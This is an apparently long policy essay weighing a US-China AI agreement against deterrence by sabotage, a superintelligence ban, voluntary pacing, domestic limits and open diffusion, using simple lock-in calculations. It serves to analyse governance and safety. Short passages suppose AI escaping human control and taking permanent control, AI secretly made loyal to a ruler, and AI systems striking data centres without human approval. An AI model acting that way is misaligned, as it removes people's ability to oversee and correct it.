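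The most unusual part of Plan A covers what happens if the agreement collapses. By then companies would have built many more chips, so a new race would go faster than the old one. Plan A therefore allows each country to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called *mutually assured compute destruction*. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in, say, Mongolia, and China could build in Canada. Each could then seize or destroy its rival's hardware without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would also have rivals deter one another by threatening AI projects, but through sabotage rather than a vulnerability both sides had agreed to.

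### Who decides what is allowed

Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain at length how each government could watch the other's hardware and destroy it, but they give almost no procedure for deciding what AI developers may do, which critics consider the plan's biggest gap. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Under Plan A, governments would learn from published research that a company was trying something dangerous, and would respond with bargaining and threats. In the scenario, governments forbid a practice once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

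Kokotajlo describes it similarly. Suppose a Chinese company develops AI that learns on the job, which makes it far more capable but undermines the usual safety methods. Foreign experts notice because the research is public. If China's regulator approves of the work and the United States doesn't, the two governments have to "yell at each other a bit". The United States might impose tariffs, and if it were frightened enough, it could destroy the hardware. Kokotajlo stresses that each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, though he hopes a more formal process with expert judges would develop later. His model is the Second World War alliance between Washington and Moscow, in which officials coordinated constantly without trusting one another or having a detailed rulebook.

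Loose terms are quicker to agree on and easier to correct. But if a deal has no written procedures and the parties disagree, the company's own government decides by default, and the work goes on unless the other side is willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

Destroying a rival's hardware would become more harmful to the attacker over time. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project could do it 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for destroying the rival's hardware would do it 10. It should act once it puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent. If AI later runs so much of the economy that retaliation would do 50 units of harm, the government should tolerate any risk up to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts that the harm would grow. He wants it to be great enough that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff, and he concedes that a future president with a plausible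 safety argument might bet that the other countries would not carry out their threat.

The prospect of heavy losses deters frivolous use only if both sides would lose about equally. A country that depended less on AI could gain on its rival by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. A country might also be tempted to threaten to withhold codes for a week during an unrelated dispute. Warning signs would be harder to read than in a nuclear crisis, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Leaders who considered these problems might refuse to sign until they knew how disputes would be settled. The agreement may lack a procedure for this because none would satisfy both countries. They could not settle a disagreement between themselves by majority vote, and neither would readily give a third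 party the deciding vote.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a betrayed government would carry out the threat. Destroying American data centres would not restore parity, since the United States could have copied its new models elsewhere first. China would also lose much of its own position. In the scenario, it has about 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent, but the United States has ten times as much as China in stored chips that the other side cannot destroy. To prevent a quick recovery, the two would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

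If they backed down, the race would resume with far more hardware. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion in AI capabilities about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

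Forethought suggests a possible fix, which is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, but two governments could no longer choose to overlook a technical breach, so the agreement would lose the informal flexibility that the UN Charter has had.

The plan's enforcement could fail in two opposite ways. If leaders do not believe the threat, the deal may collapse into a faster race than the one it replaced. If they do believe it, leaving becomes harder every year, which Kokotajlo counts among the deal's attractions. But a country that had come to depend on the new data centres would find it as hard to leave over unfair terms as to leave to pursue dangerous research.

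### The version that keeps the power

Critics also raise a more general objection to any plan for spreading power. They argue that the people running the plan would be better off with a nearly identical one that keeps the inspections and the limits on rivals but drops the protections for everyone else. Those people would therefore have little reason to carry out the original.

Plan A could itself become the lock-in because it enforces some of its terms much more strongly than others. The United States and China each have to inspect the other's data centres, and each can punish the other for refusing. But they could check compliance just as well if they showed their training records only to each other and not to the public. They could also read their own citizens' conversations with AI, or stop smaller countries from getting chips, without giving each other any reason to retaliate. The threat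 of destruction protects the two governments from each other, but nobody else can threaten them comparably.

Kokotajlo believes that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the other ways of building superintelligence that the group considered, though not less concentrated than it is today. He argues that in an unbound race, a few companies, perhaps all in one country, would develop superintelligence in secret, and their executives or the country's president could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. Under Plan A, many companies would have similar systems, and outsiders could read how each company had trained its own. He tells the interviewer that he doesn't think public research is enough to stop a president who wants to be a dictator. Defenders of the plan add that several governments, some of them democracies, would be far better than one global dictator.

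This is a good reply to someone who opposes Plan A because it might concentrate power but would accept a race, since the people who could corrupt Plan A would also be in charge during the race, with less scrutiny. But the reply does not show that governments would choose Plan A over a version that lets them keep the power. The remark about several governments also depends on the two strongest letting the others have a say.

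How much the comparison helps depends on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the two governments drop the protections for outsiders and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that they hold on to power permanently. The deal would then carry a 20 per cent risk of lock-in. In the opening illustration, the risk of lock-in by the winner of a race was 51 per cent in one case and 12.5 per cent in the other, so the deal would be much safer than the first race but worse than the second. Kokotajlo's reply will therefore be more persuasive to people who already expect the race to have a winner.

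Players in one of the AI Futures Project's war games reached something like the feared outcome. The group has run about a hundred games, around ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In this one, as Kokotajlo recalls, developers had succeeded in making their AI do what they intended, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. Europe and many Americans tried to stop it, apparently without much success. The game is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that solving the technical problem of control would not prevent it.

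A deal could give two hostile governments a reason to keep each other in power. Each would have put much of its economy within the other's reach, so each would worry about what a new government in the other country might do. If Chinese leaders expected the next American president to leave the deal, they might want the current one to stay. An American president might likewise prefer a predictable Communist Party to a revolution that put unknown people in charge of the codes. Rivalry normally gives each side some reason to expose the other's abuses and shelter its dissidents. Mutual dependence would weaken that reason, though probably not remove it.

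Some protections would survive an attempt to close the deal to outsiders. Nobody can unpublish research, so companies elsewhere would still know how to build the previous year's systems, although they would need licensed chips to run them. Kokotajlo also suggests domestic rules that would let the Supreme Court or a congressional committee check the president's power over AI, but China has no equally independent court. A stronger safeguard would be to give some outside countries keys too, and require their consent before the signatories could publish less. That would add a veto, but only over changes that reduced outside scrutiny.

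### What inspectors could see

To check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors have to know what its chips are doing. Critics fear that the monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. If most businesses, engineers and political campaigns came to rely on AI, that would be surveillance on a scale no government has had before.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text, answers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the chip rules with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that buy it have to register with the government and accept inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not turned the country into a police state. He argues that AI chips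 should be easier to regulate, because fewer and larger companies make them. An H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that only a police state could keep track of chips, but it doesn't address what governments could learn from the chips once they were in use. Alexander's comparison illustrates the risk, because pharmacies have to enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Most people accept such a record for Xanax, but they might object to a similar one of everything they ask an AI.

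Kokotajlo's reply is more direct. Only research data centres would be open to the public, while those that serve customers would stay private. For lawful investigations, he proposes an AI auditor that would search a person's files where they are stored, answer one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. He argues that this would limit what governments could do with the large amount of data they already collect.

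Critics respond that the plan's privacy guarantees are weak. It would allow AI services that keep no record of conversations only on hardware equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Hardware equivalent to up to 100 million would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If the world used its full allowance, about 0.1 per cent of its capacity would have any guarantee. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because factories and laboratories would probably use most of the rest, and a private conversation needs little computing power. But the guarantee would also depend on governments keeping their promises to their own citizens, and neither government would sacrifice its data centres because the other had broken such a promise.

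The plan would also remove a way to avoid surveillance, because after 2030 companies could no longer release new open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. Alexander concedes that this is a real loss of freedom. He thinks such models might disappear anyway, because a company that had spent $10 billion on training one would hesitate to give it away. Nobody can add reliable safeguards to a model once others have its weights, so a very capable one could help terrorists. But even people who don't run their own models benefit from having the option, because they could switch if a government started to abuse its access.

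Defenders say the deal could still work without this ban and with much more private capacity. If so, governments should include both changes. But this supports the critics on one point, because the two governments could then reduce privacy as well as expand it without weakening the deal.

### Countries outside the bargain

Most countries would live under limits that two governments had negotiated. Alexander expects the others to join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules and in return get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He says including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Kokotajlo imagines a broader group, the Consortium, that would include every country with a significant AI programme or an important part of the chip industry. He admits that the scenario is vague about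 how much power each country would have.

Countries other than the United States and China would do better on hardware than on votes. In the scenario, they own about 45 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040, compared with 12 per cent before the deal. But the chips in licensed data centres would eventually carry software that lets either Washington or Beijing stop them, even if the country that owned them objected.

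Countries that hosted the data centres would have more leverage because they could seize or destroy them. Kokotajlo thinks several would welcome this, and that a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might ask for part-ownership and a right to see what the machines were doing. But American data centres in Mongolia would reassure China only if China could reach them quickly, so the plan works best if the host cannot keep Chinese troops out. Kokotajlo calls the destruction of data centres abroad relatively bloodless, but an invasion might kill people in the host country.

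Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up, but its method of enforcement gives the two leading countries a reason to stop them. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe reached the frontier. Some European data centres would have to be within the United States' reach and others within China's. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's hardware by itself and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe secretly cooperated, the United States could not stop them. A government that foresaw this might prefer Europe to stay somewhat behind.

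The lack of formal procedures could help a rising country. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Plan A has no fixed list of privileged states, so a country that became more powerful could demand more. But its bargaining power would depend partly on how many chips it had, and the two leading countries would jointly control the chip supply.

China might refuse to sign. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, power plants and industrial robots, and its leaders may doubt that eight months would matter. Kokotajlo agrees that they probably won't want a deal while they believe time is on their side. In the scenario, the United States gives up its secrets but secures a lasting advantage in computing power. If China accepted those terms because it felt behind, it would have good reason to reopen them once it had caught up.

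### How the deal is supposed to end

Supporters of Plan A argue that the deal can't become permanent. Besides the record of arms control, Alexander gives three reasons. A government could hide the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors had missed and use them to build dangerous AI in secret, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take a little over a decade. Checking compliance will also get harder as chips and methods improve, until a university's equipment can train models that now need an enormous data centre. And a long delay leaves the world exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

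These are good reasons to expect the limits on AI to weaken, but governments could expand their controls instead of letting the deal lapse. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If production of such devices seemed likely to double, the project would consider capping sales or redesigning the chips inside them. Alexander accepts that stopping the spread of computing power altogether might require measures that look authoritarian, and he would rather finish the deal's work first.

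The deal also has no fixed end date. Kokotajlo says the parties could keep extending the pause if researchers still didn't know how to control superintelligence. That is sensible as a safety measure, but it means the deal ends when the governments enforcing it agree that AI is safe. A government that benefited from the existing ranking could keep finding reasons to wait.

If all goes well, the deal ends around 2040 with governments handing some of their authority to AI. According to Alexander, AI systems would have the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders would still set policy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the scenario presents the handover as successful but seems to avoid calling it wise. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, an objector calls the prospect "indescribably abhorrent".

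This handover matters more for lock-in than the deal that leads up to it, because the treaty lasts only eleven years, while an AI's permanent control of the world's most powerful weapons could be a lock-in. Alexander expects that each country with AI will either give its systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the systems will then bargain over any conflicts. Countries that had little bargaining power in the 2030s would enter those negotiations with little in 2040. An AI that refused to help anyone overthrow a government would protect China's rulers as reliably as it protected an elected president. If the final settlement included space, as the AI Futures Project expects, a dictator could receive permanent control of a share of it and of everyone who would ever live there.

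The parties could avoid some of this by handing over much less authority, for example by having the AI block nuclear attacks but take no part in deciding who governs. They could also let people take the authority back through a procedure the AI could not obstruct. They would then have to agree on whose consent that procedure required, which Plan A leaves to bargaining.

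## Comparing an agreement with the other options

The argument from the race compares a binding agreement only with a race that no agreement restrains, but there are other options. Governments could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, or ban superintelligence altogether. Companies could slow down voluntarily. Each country could limit how much AI any one group controls, or developers could spread AI so widely that nobody monopolises it. An agreement might cause less lock-in than a race but still cause more than one of these other options would.

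### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that this prospect would discourage anyone from starting such a project. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks could escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the argument as partly a forecast, because frightened governments might do this whether or not anyone recommended it.

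Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking before the rival has finished its system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They think the clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Frontier projects are also easy targets at present because their data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, their security is lax, and a hostile state could block their chip supply for months or years.

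Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and saboteurs stop nine attempts in ten. A state that gives up gets nothing, while a state that tries gets 10 on average. The threat deters a state only if a failed attempt leaves it more than about 11 worse off than giving up would, for example through wasted hardware or further reprisals.

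Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and if it ignored repeated warnings its rivals would learn what it intended. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if this protection worked against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would be left, and firing them at a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war.

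MAIM's supporters want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like an escalation. But AI companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves, and a rival could not easily tell whether a company was guarding against criminals or preparing to race.

One critic also warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier trigger for a response. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test which attacks would qualify. But a government may not know that its rival considers a new training method intolerable, whereas it would know that it was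 attacking a power grid.

Deterrence formally entrenches little, since there is no text to amend and any state can change its mind about what it will tolerate. In practice, it gives a veto only to states that can sabotage others. Brazil, for instance, would probably have no say in whether the United States or China went ahead. Deterrence also wouldn't stop a government from using the AI it already has against its own citizens.

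Supporters of deterrence do not expect it to last. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They argue that rivals who can see and damage each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections, which would make an enforceable agreement possible. On this view, deterrence is a way to reach an agreement, so the same doubts about the agreement's amendment rule would return once it was negotiated.

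### Banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international ban in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control AI that is vastly smarter than people, so no country has an interest in building it or letting others build it. If every government believed this, the commitment problem would largely disappear because no state would gain by cheating, but a government that thought it could control such AI would still be tempted to cheat.

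An agreed ban would forbid only one kind of system and leave other uses of AI to each country, so it would entrench far fewer values than a detailed specification would. It also looks enforceable for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly to American designs and with lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Big data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

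These facts also determine who would have power under a ban. The United States and its partners could cut off another country's supply of chips, but few countries could do the same to them. Miotti proposes that members use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who try to build superintelligence. Members could use the same measures to hold back a competitor whose AI was permitted. A fixed ceiling on capability would let other countries catch up with the leaders, but only if the leaders kept selling them chips.

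Miotti wants governments to act quickly because he thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. The ban would then either fail or have to cover increasingly ordinary computers. He gives no date or condition for ending the ban. A lasting ban would lock in the absence of a technology rather than the rule of a particular group. How bad that would be depends on whether anyone could have learned to build superintelligence safely.

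Miotti compares the ban to nuclear non-proliferation, noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence for a ban, because deterrence may explain it just as well, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The campaign for a ban has unusually broad support. Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, all backed the call for one in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned about superintelligence and asked for binding limits. But Miotti admits that Washington has very little interest in international cooperation.

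### Slowing down voluntarily

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first of these and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Evaluators could tell the public how fast a company was moving, but they would not slow it down unless it had agreed to act on what they found.

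Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

A company can change its own voluntary promise without anyone's permission, which makes such promises easy to correct but also easy to abandon. If each of six companies had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all six would keep it is about 53 per cent, and a single company that did not slow down would give the other five a reason to speed up again. Even if all six companies kept their promises, those promises would not restrain developers in China.

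Some employees of AI companies have therefore asked governments, in an open letter, to set the pace of AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds with a more limited plan. The government would first identify the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. It would then give companies that passed this point incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to making existing AI more widely useful. Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments did it badly.

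They would reject any policy that systematically disadvantaged cautious companies or countries, or that created a regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. The second danger is realistic, because companies that can agree on how fast to develop AI can also agree on rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. A government that wanted advice on those rules would probably ask the leading companies, because they know the most about frontier AI. An agreement to slow down could then entrench today's leaders.

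Fist and colleagues also want to extend America's lead over China, to give American developers more time for safety work and the government more leverage in negotiations. A country twelve months ahead could spend six of those months on safety and still be in front. But China would not know that the United States planned to use its lead this way, and a widening gap could give it a reason to race harder or resort to sabotage.

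### Limits within each country

A country can restrain its own rulers and companies without a rival's consent. For example, it can guard against AI-enabled coups by checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. A legislature can usually amend such measures, so they are less likely than a treaty to preserve a mistake. But this also means that a government that controls the legislature can repeal them when they constrain it.

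Several proposals before the US Congress would help outsiders see what AI companies are doing. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they consider risks before using a new model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These rules would make it harder to keep a dangerous model secret, but they would not stop a company's leaders from misusing one.

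Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish their *model behaviour specifications*, the documents that describe the values and principles they train a model to follow. These are much looser than the machine-checkable specifications in Dalrymple and colleagues' design. Publication would let people check whether a model is supposed to obey the law or its maker's chief executive if the two conflict, but they would still need tests to find out what it does.

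Armed forces matter most here, because a would-be dictator with loyal machines needs fewer willing soldiers. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American military adopts AI (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but neither has passed. In September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Even a law requiring human involvement might not prevent a coup, since one loyal officer could approve the orders for an entire drone army.

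Domestic limits could make a country's victory in an AI race less bad, though they do not make it less likely. If several institutions had to approve the use of the country's most powerful systems, no single person would rule, but foreigners would still be subject to a country where they had no vote.

### Spreading AI more widely

If many countries and companies had similar AI, the race might have no winner. To bring this about, developers could publish their models' weights, chipmakers could sell to everyone, and governments could help poorer countries build data centres. But publishing weights does not equalise power by itself, because those with the most chips can run far more copies of a model. It also can't be undone once people have downloaded the model, whereas a parliament can repeal a law that turns out to be a mistake.

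Access to a model through its developer can be withdrawn, so it is a poor safeguard against domination. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. Countries that relied on such models would depend on decisions made in Washington.

American policy mostly restricts the spread of the hardware too. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy, and only with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad,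 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Chinese companies are spreading AI by releasing cheap open models. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that China or the United States will gain a lasting lead, but he worries about the values that come with these models. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values". If hundreds of millions of people abroad learned history from such systems, the Communist Party's views could spread even if China didn't win the AI race.

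Drexel's own example of the internet suggests that a technology is far from certain to spread its makers' values. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance. Other countries could likewise adapt Chinese models for purposes that the Chinese developers would dislike. Spreading AI would probably do less than a race to entrench a single ruler, but it wouldn't guarantee which values become common.

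### What Washington and Beijing have tried

By late 2026 governments had begun to discuss restraint, but they had not agreed to anything that would bind AI. In September Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as evidence of the race. On 24 September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He claimed that China agreed and said that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

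The next day, the two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text, which calls it the "AI Dialogue". The governments planned the next exchange for November.

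Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

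Back in Washington, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Neither government gave details, and at the end of November they still had not explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

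The military agreement could still be valuable. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would encourage states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did to some extent with its "dead hand" system. They think automation might particularly appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But an outsider could hardly check whether an officer had thought about an AI's recommendation or had just pressed a button. The agreement also limits only how states use AI in war, not how fast they develop it. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries.

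This gives a little support to premise 4, that rivals can agree in time. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing joint ones in eight weeks, so political obstacles can shrink quickly, though they can also return quickly. He told one reporter that he would oppose regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

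Drexel thinks the United States should pursue such agreements for its own advantage. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech presented America as the responsible superpower and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Later treaties limited the number of nuclear weapons, which let the United States seek an advantage in their quality at a lower cost. A country could likewise draft an AI agreement that preserves its lead by restricting only what its rival does well.

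Some Americans would rather win first and negotiate afterwards. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs. Agreement would be easy to get because China would have little choice by then. But China would also have no way to make America keep its promise, and America would set the terms, even if they were generous.

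### When a bargain entrenches less than a race

Each option could entrench different people, and each would end in a different way.

| Option | Who could become entrenched | What could end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Signatories with vetoes | The amendment rule, expiry or collapse |
| Threatened sabotage | States able to attack others' projects | Projects that are too well protected to sabotage |
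| Ban on superintelligence | States that control the supply of chips | Members' consent, or computing too cheap to monitor |
| Voluntary pacing | Today's leading companies | Any company's decision to speed up |
| Domestic limits | Whoever governs the winning country | New legislation, or a ruler who ignores the law |
| Wider spread | Owners of the most chips, and makers of popular models | Competition, though nobody can recall released weights |

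A calculation shows when a binding agreement is better than a race. If *p* is the chance that a race without an agreement ends in lasting control by one party, and that outcome has a severity of 1, then the expected entrenchment from racing is *p*.

Let *r* be the chance that a bargain hardens into something nobody can change, and *B* the severity of that. A *B* of 0.6 means that a hardened bargain is as bad as a 60 per cent chance of one-party control. Let *f* be the chance that the bargain collapses and the race resumes with the same *p* as before. In the remaining cases the bargain holds and stays open to amendment, which counts as zero. The expected entrenchment from trying to bind AI is therefore *r*·*B* + *f*·*p*, and binding entrenches less than racing when

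*r*·*B* < *p*(1 − *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.3, *B* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, since nobody has measured any of them. The two options are then equally entrenching when *p* is 0.3. Binding is better than racing when *p* is 0.4 (it scores 0.34 against 0.40) and worse when *p* is 0.1 (0.22 against 0.10). Two people can therefore agree about everything that might go wrong with a bargain and still disagree about whether to sign it, because one expects the race to have a winner and the other doesn't.

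The terms of the bargain matter just as much. If a better amendment rule reduced *B* from 0.6 to 0.2, the break-even value of *p* would fall to 0.1. If a hardened bargain were as bad as rule by a winner, the break-even value would rise to 0.5.

The comparison so far assumes that a failed attempt at an agreement does no harm. It could make the race worse, for instance if one side used the talks to catch up in secret. The resumed race could also be faster, as it would be under AI 2040's plan. But a failed attempt could also help, if inspections reduced mistrust or researchers used the time to make AI safer. The table below changes only the chance that the resumed race has a lasting winner.

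| Chance of a lasting winner after a collapse, compared with *p* | Break-even value of *p* |
|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 0.26 |
| Unchanged | 0.30 |
| A quarter higher | 0.36 |
| Half as high again | 0.45 |
| Twice as high, up to certainty | 0.58 |

When *p* is 0.4, binding is better if a failed agreement does no harm and worse if it raises the danger by half. People who favour binding should therefore care about how an agreement would end as well as whether rivals will sign it.

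The same method can compare a bargain with deterrence by threatened sabotage. Deterrence has fewer fixed terms, so suppose it has only a 10 per cent chance of hardening, with the same severity of 0.6, but a 60 per cent chance of collapsing. If *p* is 0.4, deterrence scores 0.30, which is better than either the bargain or the race. If its collapse raised the chance of a winner by half, it would score 0.42 and be the worst of the three. On these figures, a looser arrangement can be less entrenching than a bargain, as long as its collapse does not make a winner much more likely.

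Better domestic limits would also weaken the case for a bargain. If they reduced the severity of victory from 1 to 0.7, because several institutions in the winning country would share control, the break-even value of *p* would rise from 0.30 to about 0.43. But the winner would need to have such limits and keep them after it has won. A treaty could require each party to have them, so governments need not choose between a treaty and domestic limits.

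### Harms besides entrenchment

The calculation includes only lock-in by a human winner, but AI that escapes human control could also cause lock-in. Suppose an unbound race has a 10 per cent chance of producing a lasting human winner and a 20 per cent chance of leaving AI in permanent control. If both outcomes are equally severe and a working bargain prevents both, the relevant risk is 30 per cent. The bargain then breaks even, although it looked clearly worse when the calculation included only the 10 per cent chance of a human winner (*p* = 0.1). Someone who doubts that anyone will win the race may therefore still want a bargain to reduce the risk of AI taking control.

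The risk of war can also change the ranking. In the earlier example with *p* at 0.4, deterrence beat the bargain by 0.04. If deterrence also made a nuclear war 5 percentage points more likely, and such a war was as bad as lasting control by one party, the bargain would be better overall. Governments that choose the least entrenching option without counting the risk of war could end up bombing each other's data centres to prevent lock-in.

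Restraint also has drawbacks. A ban might delay treatments that AI could have helped find, and people who died in the meantime would gain nothing from a more open future. Partly for this reason, Fist and colleagues want any pacing policy to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. Monitoring could also deprive people of privacy long before an agreement became permanent.

A measure of entrenchment is also of little use for judging whether what lasts is good. Later generations might be glad to inherit a permanent rule against engineering a pandemic, while a cruel government could do terrible things in ten years and then fall. People might reasonably accept a higher risk of permanent rules like that one to avoid such a government. They might also care about who decides, and prefer an arrangement that most countries had consented to over a slightly more flexible one that two governments had imposed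 on them.
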